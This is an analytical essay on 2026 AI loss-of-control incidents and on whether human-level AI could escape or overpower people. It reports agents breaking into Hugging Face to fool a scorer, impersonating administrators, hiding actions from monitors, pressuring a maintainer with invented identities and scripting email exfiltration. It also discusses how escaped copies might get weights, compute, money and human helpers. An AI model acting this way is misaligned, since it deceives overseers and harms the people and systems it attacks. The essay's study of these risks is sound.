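Anadolu Agency reported in July that 15 systems had run the package and that the faulty tests went back to April, so some of these breaches probably went unnoticed for months. All four incidents count as deviations because of the harm they did. The deleted records are the clearest case of destruction, and the deletion could have done much more harm if the business had kept no backups and many people had depended on it. The package would have needed to spread to thousands of systems instead of 15 to cause widespread harm.

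These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had asked its models to attack something, and at least one of them attacked the wrong target. That is alarming, but a model could make this mistake because it had wrong information, without pursuing an objective that its developer didn't intend.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is harder to explain as a mistake. In its most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to persuade them to run malicious code, something AISI had never seen before. Techdirt's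 *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes these findings from AISI's report. A security alert caught the agent after it used an anonymity network to get round restrictions. Hindustan Times counts 19 such actions in AISI's tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's case is also a deviation, since the accounts describe an attempt and no large loss. It would have ranked a degree higher if the maintainer had approved the code and banks or power companies had relied on the project. The maintainer's suspicion was part of what prevented that outcome.

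Agents have behaved similarly in smaller cases outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. In May they made edits under an administrator's name and created an account whose name differed from the administrator's by one lookalike letter. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported as early as December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Running the scripts for a few weeks inside a large company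 could have done real damage, though probably less than $1.4 billion.

Looking at incidents one at a time may understate their total harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. At that rate, there would be about 4,100 incidents in a year, which would cost $1.4 billion in total if the average loss were about $340,000. Most incidents probably cost far less. The count covers only reported incidents, so it can rise because people are paying more attention.

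More attention can also produce false alarms. After computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US aviation in November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, but said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports ordinary causes, including a software bug and a router installation, and no evidence of malicious AI.

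### Were the agents "rogue"?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." He added that they could easily happen in financial markets too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get.

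Russell was a little too dramatic when he said that the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then "came back" and took control of a large part of OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents took over parts of its research systems, and the most serious takeover, on July 19, involved a separate test and a different model. But agents did gain administrator control of some of OpenAI's computers without its permission. He is clearly right under the EU's definition of loss of control, which covers any failure to reliably direct a model. He is wrong under the stricter definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control.

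In Techdirt, Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. Willison prefers "accidental attack". A reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, which made hiding information and influencing the evaluator useful. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds the speed and autonomy of the attack new, but not the methods. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

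There is good reason to stop calling these agents "rogue", since the word suggests a machine that has turned against its makers, and investigators found nothing of the kind. Badly set up tests explain much of what happened at Anthropic, which had left access open, but less of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents had to break through security barriers. Most of the agents were only trying to pass a test, but this was still misalignment, because OpenAI wanted them to demonstrate a skill and they tried to fool the scorer instead. OpenAI accepts this, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

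### Does the motive change the expected harm?

The agents' motive affects what they would do next, but not the damage they have already done. Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials whether the agents were seeking power or a good score.

An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has a natural stopping point. One of the main coordinators in July apparently stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it found no link to the test. An agent seeking lasting power would have had good reason to stay, hide, and keep its access for later. A task-focused agent also does damage only where that helps with the task, so most of its victims lose data or time rather than their whole business.

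This reassurance depends on the task, though. ExploitGym ends when an agent submits its answer, but a human-level system might have a job with no end, such as increasing a company's profits, and would always have more to gain from extra money or access. The 66 July agents that were interested in credentials and shared resources already sought such things in pursuit of a narrow goal. This fits the definition of power-seeking, even though none of them needed to value power for its own sake.

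Motive also affects how often harm occurs. Over-persistent agents may cause many small incidents, while agents that seek lasting control might cause very few but enormous ones. The expected cost could be the same. For example, 1,000 incidents a year at $1 million each cost $1 billion, which is also the expected yearly cost of a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. But a society can learn from small incidents and correct its mistakes, while it may not recover from an enormous one.

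OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software it uses for customers. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but much less so for a system that nobody controls, because nobody could ensure that it kept running in that setting.

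### What experiments had shown before 2026

Researchers were running experiments to look for dangerous tendencies in AI systems well before these incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and colleagues, reviews 19 such studies. The studies cover eight properties that could contribute to loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and strategic deception.

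Three authors independently rated whether each study measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold in the real world. They marked each point "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority mark counted. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly "caution" marks made the evidence "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. Mostly "reasonable" marks would have made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

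Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while reward hacking had only two studies. The evidence on autonomous replication was rated speculative because its two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, partly because models might answer questions about themselves from memory. Loss of control overall was rated weakly plausible.

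"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Two studies with equally artificial settings could receive the same grade even if a model deceived people in 5% of trials in one and 90% in the other. So a "weakly plausible" danger might be very likely, even though the studies of it are poor. However, the selection of studies is biased toward evidence of danger, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

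The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out every model in the 2026 incidents. None of its 19 studies scored well on whether the findings would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers could not responsibly run a realistic enough experiment on the most dangerous properties. OpenAI accidentally ran something like that experiment when its agents attacked a real company in order to fool a scorer, and the evidence for reward hacking is now much stronger as a result. The review's verdict on situational awareness also looks out of date. The July agents identified their test, found the paper about it and realised that copies of themselves were running in parallel, although they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

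If anything, the incident is evidence against self-preservation. Some agents ended their own runs to get information the group was seeking. Many of them believed they could no longer pass, so they may have had little to lose. Ending their runs also helped the other copies continue.

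## How many copies could run, and could people shut them down?

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A human-level system could run in far greater numbers, because developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their computers can handle. If AI is no smarter than people, its most obvious way to overpower them is through large numbers. Having many copies could also make the AI harder to switch off.

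### Karnofsky's sum

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that machines with ordinary human abilities would be dangerous enough to worry about. Others had worried about machines that could outthink everyone. He compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would be right to worry about those people, he says, so we should worry about a similar number of AIs. He assumes that the AIs work together and want to attack, and leaves aside why they would want to.

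His numbers depend on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He based both costs on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. He supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the developer uses as much computing to run copies as it used for training, the sum is:

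10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

By this calculation, the developer could run about 300 million copies non-stop for a year, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this as only a starting point, because copies that can do skilled work can earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

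The chips still exist when training ends, so the copies could keep running year after year. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes a fixed amount of computing that the developer uses once. The number of copies running at once also depends on how quickly the chips did the training. If they performed their 10³⁰ operations in three months, they could run more than a billion copies at a time.

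### The sum with a real training run

No known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's model Grok 4. With that figure, the sum becomes:

5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 years

This is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's result. A copy doesn't sleep, so it works about as many hours a week as four full-time employees, and 160,000 copies would match the hours of roughly 670,000 employees, the workforce of an enormous company. They could do a great deal of harm, but they wouldn't rival humanity in numbers, as Karnofsky's argument requires them to.

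But the gap may not last. Epoch finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would grow 2,000-fold in a little under five years. A human-level AGI might also need much more training than Grok 4 did, in which case its developer would own many more computers to run it on.

### What a copy costs to run

The running cost is the shakiest number in the sum. Karnofsky's figure is a guess about a system that didn't exist, but newer models provide a rough check. Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token. The harder problem is deciding how many tokens amount to a person's work, and Epoch tried two methods:

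- People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to about 240,000 tokens, or eight a second. A copy at this pace would need about 1 to 5 trillion operations per second.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of the person's time. A copy would then need about 3 to 170 trillion operations per second.

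Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) is towards the top of the second range. An older method assumes that a copy needs as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch estimates at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Operations per second for each copy | Copy-years from Grok 4's training computing | Copy-years from Karnofsky's 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
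| 10¹⁵ (the brain estimate) | 16,000 | 32 million |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 160,000 | 320 million |
| 10¹³ | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10¹² | 16 million | 32 billion |

These results are probably somewhat too high, however much computation each copy needs, because chips run models inefficiently. Epoch assumes they reach only 5% to 30% of their top speed. If training uses the chips more efficiently than that, the same machines will support fewer copies than the division suggests.

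The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research on the subject. If the computing that a human-level copy needs fell as fast, the right answer would move down the table by slightly more than one row each year. But developers could spend the savings on more demanding models, in which case the number of copies might not rise much.

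### Counting the world's computers

A developer can run a model on more machines than it used for training, so it makes more sense to count all the computers that could run the model. Epoch made such a count for OpenAI in 2025, estimating that it used chips equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit of AI computing, to run models that produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that total by a person's 240,000 tokens a day gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of software work gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

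The interval is so wide that the central figure means little by itself. The brain method gives only about 100,000 workers on the same chips. (Epoch says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is 70 times 100,000.) Even 7 million GPT-5 workers could not replace 7 million employees, because GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks in most jobs.

The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, and assuming the chips are used as heavily as Epoch assumed for OpenAI's, that stock could run about 36 million copies at once. Epoch AI finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

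Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that 33 to 171 million agents using today's most capable models could run at once by the end of 2027. Running non-stop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye calculated how many chips manufacturers could make from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

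So Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies is nearly twice the top of the range for the best models, but far below the figure for a cheaper one. The hardware may exist eight or nine years earlier than he supposed. But that hardware is the whole world's supply of chips, while he estimated that the one developer that trained the model could run 300 million copies.

The forecast also depends on hardware, and delays in building data centres could hold it up. Recent growth has been very fast, however. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents rose much more than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold, because agents keep a long record of their work in memory and the newest chips handle this much better. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that when Epoch checked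 its calculations against a real model, one of Nvidia's newest chips achieved only about half the predicted output. It also reports that Epoch expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips will be a smaller improvement than the last.

One developer has only part of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a ninth of the world's total. A ninth of Li and Bye's range is 4 to 19 million agents. OpenAI's share could rise, since its computing power grew about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A few million to 20 million copies of one misaligned model therefore seems a reasonable guess for the end of 2027, if a human-level copy needs no more computing power than today's best agents. It may well need more. Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and *Our latest work* reports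 that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

For harm that stops short of a takeover, the difference between 3 million copies and 300 million may not matter much. Only 1,400 copies doing $1 million of damage each would reach the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control.

### Are large numbers as useful as they look?

Some critics say that many fast copies working together are no longer human-level AI. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum post, imagines many copies of human minds running on computers, all thinking fast and holding identical values. It concludes that a comparable AI would probably kill everyone if it escaped. One commenter objects that this is "literally a superintelligence", because it amounts to all of humanity with perfect coordination. Computers might instead run human-level intelligence at only a fiftieth of human speed for several decades.

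The commenter is right about the label. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in about a week, and a large group of such copies would be superhuman by any sensible standard. But the objection is only reassuring if such a group is hard to create, and a company that has one human-level copy can create it by buying chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, expected a leading company to run about 1 million copies, each already superintelligent, at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing. Karnofsky's calculation assumes no extra speed. The computing that could support his 300 million copies at human speed could instead support 6 million at 50 times human speed.

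A better objection is that more capable AI could cost more to run, which would mean fewer copies. Many of today's models get better answers by producing more tokens before they reply. In Li and Bye's figures, the best models support 11 to 58 times fewer agents than a cheap one does. If a human-level system needed 100 times as much computing as today's best agents, all the chips in Li and Bye's forecast could run only 330,000 to 1.7 million copies. But if costs kept falling 13-fold a year, that 100-fold difference would delay a large population by less than two years.

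The copies might also fail to work together. Identical training doesn't guarantee that they want the same outcome. If training has taught a model to increase the profits of whichever company it works for, two copies at rival companies will be opponents. Models from different developers have even less in common. AIs might also have trouble trusting each other. Karnofsky suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but then a person could read the messages, or join in while pretending to be an AI. Any method that lets one AI verify another's intentions would probably help people verify them too.

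This is a serious weakness in the argument for total defeat, since Karnofsky assumes coordination and says little about how it would happen. He also thinks a balance of power between companies and governments wouldn't help much, because the outcome depends on the combined strength of AIs against people. That is true only if the AIs are all on the same side. Copies of two different models cooperated in the Hugging Face breach, but they were taking the same test and had similar aims. Hugging Face then used a third company's model to analyse the attack. Misaligned systems can work for people against other misaligned systems, at least when doing so serves their own aims.

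Finally, a developer may struggle to use millions of new workers. Phil Trammell of Epoch argued in July 2026 that progress in automated research may depend on how well people or machines can divide the work and combine the results. Suppose nine-tenths of a project can be split among any number of workers, and the last tenth has to be done one step at a time. Ten workers would finish it about five times as fast as one, but a million workers would finish it only about ten times as fast. Experiments and factory work also take time, however many copies are running. Li and Bye aren't sure there will be enough demand for all the agents the chips could run.

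This makes it less likely that a large population of AIs would quickly gain power through its inventions, but it is much less reassuring about harm that copies can do separately. A million copies could each defraud a different person, or do their jobs badly in different offices, without sharing a plan or even knowing about one another.

### Surviving outside the developer's control

People can unplug the computers that the copies run on, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make it harder for a hostile AI to succeed. He doesn't find this very comforting, because he expects that a large population of copies would find some way to protect itself. To survive outside its developer's control, a system would need its weights, computers, money and probably some human help.

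The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and a copy can't run without them. If a company keeps its model private, the system has to get this file past the company's security to run elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is no security to get past. No model in the incidents described earlier stole its weights and kept running elsewhere, although agents at OpenAI did gain administrator access to research systems.

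The copy then needs a computer that can run it. It could break into one, or rent one, since customers don't usually have to appear in person. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a laboratory prototype, built by university researchers, of a virus that uses an AI model to break into computers and then runs the model on their chips. Such a virus wouldn't need money or human helpers, at least if its model can run on the machines it infects. The best models need much more powerful hardware at first, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that consumer hardware can match leading performance within a year. An escaped model would therefore have more places to hide as it got older, though by then people would have better models to search for it.

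Income would help the system grow. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100. An escaped copy that earned $50 and cost $10 to run could pay for itself and four more copies. However, it would have to compete with legal copies of the same or better models. If these pushed the price of the work down to $5, the escaped copy couldn't cover its own running costs. Honest work would be a good source of money only while AI labour was scarce. Theft and fraud wouldn't have this problem, but they attract attention.

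Competing with the companies would also take a lot of money. Epoch estimates that Anthropic is spending almost $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. In the cheapest of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced, an AI steals $3 billion, which would cover about four weeks of that spending.

People could help the AIs by signing contracts, holding bank accounts and buying property. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit them with lies, threats or real promises, such as better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The helpers could then rent servers for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where copies can run safely. The authorities might find it hard to spot because it would legally belong to people. Some helpers wouldn't know who they were working for. An agent in a UK government test has already used invented identities to pressure a real person, and in October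 2026 agents in another company's test impersonated staff while probing Epoch's website.

Direct evidence about whether current models could do all of this is poor. The two studies of autonomous replication that Uuk and colleagues reviewed conflict, and neither tested a model from 2026. The 2026 incidents show that agents can break into computers and deceive people, but not that a model can combine these skills with a steady income and keep running for months while people hunt for it.

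### What people could switch off

Shutting down copies is easiest when they all run in their developer's own data centre. Many of the Hugging Face attackers suddenly stopped without anyone having to find them or negotiate with them. But the keys they left behind still worked for other agents a week later.

Escaped copies are harder to deal with, and how hard depends on how many there are. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI works out at about 15 digital workers per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 1,000 chips could run about 15,000 workers and would use as much electricity as 500 American homes. (Epoch's full interval gives a range of 800 to 600,000 workers.) A group this size could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, or rent space in several data centres without standing out. A group that grew to use 1% of the world's chips in early 2026 might contain 2 million workers, but it would use about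 as much power as 80,000 homes. Whoever supplied the electricity and chips would probably ask who was paying.

So escaped copies cannot be both numerous and hidden. Karnofsky thinks they might get around this by staying on the company's own servers and faking the signs of useful work. The vulnerability that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors makes this seem less far-fetched than it did in 2022. But hiding a data centre's entire output from the people paying for it would be far harder.

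Limiting the number of human-level copies would not completely solve the problem. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with few AIs and plenty of spare computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy could hack or rent a few servers, earn money and multiply. At present, spare computers are scarcer than this suggests. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so an escaped copy would have to outbid or rob somebody who is using them. If companies build far more chips than they can find work for, as Li and Bye think they might, idle computers would become cheap and easy to find.

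A misaligned system may not need to escape, though. As long as people find it useful, they will pay for its chips and electricity and let it into their businesses. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create a huge number of AIs because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Nearly all the copies would be in known places where people could switch them off, but people would have strong reasons not to.

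If the system ran hospital networks, payments and electricity grids for thousands of organisations, turning it off everywhere would cause some of the damage people were trying to prevent. An organisation that turned off only its own copies wouldn't affect the others, and each would want somebody else to go first. If the evidence of danger was ambiguous, managers would probably keep the system running, as OpenAI's staff kept their tests running after the alert in June. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a large revolt, but he points out that civil wars can also start very quickly despite warning signs.

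### What AI still needs from people

Even if nobody could switch the AIs off, they would still depend on people. Human-level AGI works only through a computer, so it can't replace a failed transformer or mine copper unless somebody has built robots for the job. Chips would be especially hard to make without people. Epoch AI lists three critical inputs for the most advanced ones: logic chips made with the newest manufacturing processes, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. All three depend on specialised factories, which need their own suppliers.

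If 5% of existing chips failed each year and nobody made replacements, half would still work after 13 years. Electricity would be a problem much sooner, because power stations and grids need fuel and constant repair. AIs that killed or disabled most of humanity at today's level of automation would probably lose their own power supply soon afterwards.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes marking the end of this dependence at the point when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks AIs could plausibly reach this point within 5 to 10 years. They would need robots that could do every necessary physical job, including making chips and building more robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says AIs will more likely than not get there within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is unlikely.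 Lee's doubts seem reasonable, since chip factories take years to build even though models can improve in months. But AIs that were good at engineering might help speed up construction.

Cotra says that AIs seem to need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction. That holds for AIs that want to keep existing. An AI with a short-term goal might not care whether the power stayed on, and one that misjudged its needs might destroy something it depended on.

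An AI's dependence on people also protects them much less against harms other than extinction. Workers only have power over an AI if they know they are working for it and can refuse together. A technician who repairs a data centre usually doesn't know what is running on the machines, and needs the pay. An AI that needed people could hire, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers who depended on their subjects have often done.

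Ajeya Cotra suggests tracking weaker milestones, such as how many people a population of AIs would need and whether those people would have to be experts. If ordinary workers could follow an AI's instructions, it would need far fewer specialists on its side. Cotra has also described a much later stage, in which machines outdo people at every physical task and every country relies on a fully automated military. She thinks it would then be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. Human-level AI would become dangerous well before that stage, because people might be unable or unwilling to switch it off even while it still needed millions of them to keep it running.

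## Could human-level AI cause mass damage on purpose?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a single human-level AI "could very plausibly kill everyone", even if it never improved or copied itself. In a comment on the forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, he imagines an AI with the abilities of an ambitious, intelligent, charismatic and methodical person but radically nonhuman motives. If he is right, a developer would gain very little safety by running one copy instead of millions.

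### Is the wish to kill everyone the only thing missing?

Byrnes points out that almost nobody with those abilities has ever patiently tried to wipe out humanity, so humanity's survival is poor evidence that such a person would fail. He adds that the danger from such people grows every year as technology improves, particularly biotechnology.

Another reader of the post replied that many capable people have tried to wipe out some *part* of humanity, and very few have succeeded. Someone in the thread answered that the few successes are a much stronger reason for pessimism than the failures are for optimism.

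That answer works better for many AIs than for one. If each attempt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But Byrnes's claim is about a single AI, so the relevant figure is the low success rate of each attempt. The successes are also weak evidence that an AI could kill everyone. People who destroyed whole groups usually had a state behind them, with soldiers and officials who expected to survive and often to profit. Hardly anyone would knowingly help to kill all of humanity, so an AI would have to deceive nearly all of its helpers.

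The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the few groups that have wanted to commit mass murder and had the money and trained scientists to attempt it. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. So mass murder is hard even for people with the motive and the money. But an AI would have some advantages over a cult. It wouldn't fall ill or fear prison, and it would be competent in every relevant subject, whereas Aum needed separate specialists in chemistry and biology.

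Another comment on the post suggests that early human-level systems may be less inclined than humans to make long-term plans for power, because evolution favored such plans in humans and an AI's training may not reward them. That could well be true of some systems, but developers train for persistence because customers want long tasks finished. OpenAI had trained most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in this way.

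Byrnes's argument shows why we shouldn't be reassured that nobody has done it so far, but it doesn't show how one AI would do it. Without that explanation, "very plausibly" seems too strong.

### Damage through computers

Cyberattacks are the most obvious means of doing deliberate damage, because a human-level AGI already works through a computer and doesn't need people to carry out physical tasks for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that the Hugging Face breach did minimal economic damage, but argues that a swarm of more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such agents could seize control of the whole internet by building a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of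 billions of dollars.

He wrote this in September 2026, so he means March to September 2027. He is forecasting what a swarm could do by then, not that one will do it.

His figure is far above the losses from any past cyber event. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record, at about $10 billion. In that 2017 attack, Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code spread by itself through company networks and destroyed their data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, which the insurance firm Parametrix estimated cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

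If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Amodei is describing at least as much damage as 20 NotPetya attacks would cause. That $200 billion is about 140 times the threshold for bounded loss of control, and Stix and colleagues found no scenarios between $6.3 billion and $2.3 trillion, the range it falls in.

His damage figure is low for a takeover of the whole internet. The world produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day, so an internet shutdown that cut output by a fifth for a month would cost $1.8 trillion. Damage in the hundreds of billions would fit a short disruption, or a botnet that left most machines working so that its operator could keep using them.

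Several security experts rejected the forecast in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality. He has a point, since Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at the time frame or the dollar figure.

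But an attacker could do enormous damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising only a few widely used software providers. IBTimes UK also expects that disrupting a few such providers could affect banking, aviation and cloud services. The CrowdStrike outage showed how far one supplier's failure can spread, even though it was an accident and the company corrected it quickly. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was attempting something similar to the first step of NotPetya.

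Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run. If the swarm uses a company's model, the company can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody still has to supply the computing power. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, a number of malicious users have already switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

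Lee's leash would probably do more to shorten an attack than to prevent one. The AI doesn't have to run on every hijacked machine, since a few hundred copies could write ordinary malicious software and direct it on millions of devices. Cutting off the copies would leave that software in place but unable to adapt to defenders, which would make a botnet hard to sustain. The leash would help much less against an attack like NotPetya, which did most of its damage within hours and needed no further instructions.

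Sabin also notes that OpenAI had switched off the safety classifiers on the agents that Amodei extrapolates from. This objection matters for the models that companies sell, but not much for an escaped copy, which would run without classifiers.

Human-level AI should be able to carry out an attack on the scale of NotPetya, because skilled people have already done so. Causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would require many such attacks before defenders adapted, or the failure of something nearly everyone depends on. The AI would also have to gain something from the destruction, and an AI that wanted computers for its own use would have good reason to leave them running.

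### Biological weapons

Cyberattacks mostly cost people money and waste their time. They would kill large numbers only if they cut off power, water or medical care for a long time, whereas a disease could kill millions directly. But much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from studies of "uplift", which measure how much AI helps a person do something they couldn't otherwise do. These studies are about the danger of people turning AI into a weapon, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes from the danger of people losing control of it.

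A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Access to the models made no significant difference to how well the novices did in the laboratory. But a trial this small can easily miss a moderate effect. If, for example, 4 out of 76 people had succeeded without AI and 8 out of 77 with it, the success rate would have roughly doubled, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The models are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

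People who find such results reassuring often appeal to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments based on this idea may create a false sense of security. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One man's success with chemistry is weak evidence about biology, where Aum's scientists failed, but it shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills that experts assume are out of reach.

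The novice trial is an even poorer guide to what an AI would do on its own. It measured how much difference AI makes to beginners, whose lack of practical skill limits that difference no matter how good the advice is. An AI with its own plan could try to hire or deceive people with years of training instead.

The trial could also make an AI look more dangerous than it is. The novices were willing participants, whereas an AI that works only through a computer can't do physical work itself, and skilled helpers might ask awkward questions, refuse, or call the police. The result is therefore not evidence of safety, but it also doesn't justify assuming that an AI acting alone would do better. Testing whether an AI could get sustained help from experts who didn't know what they were helping with would be far more useful, but a realistic experiment would be very hard to run responsibly.

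### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Another team at RAND asked in 2025 whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or a change in the climate. They considered only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it.

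*Nuclear war.* The team concluded that even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

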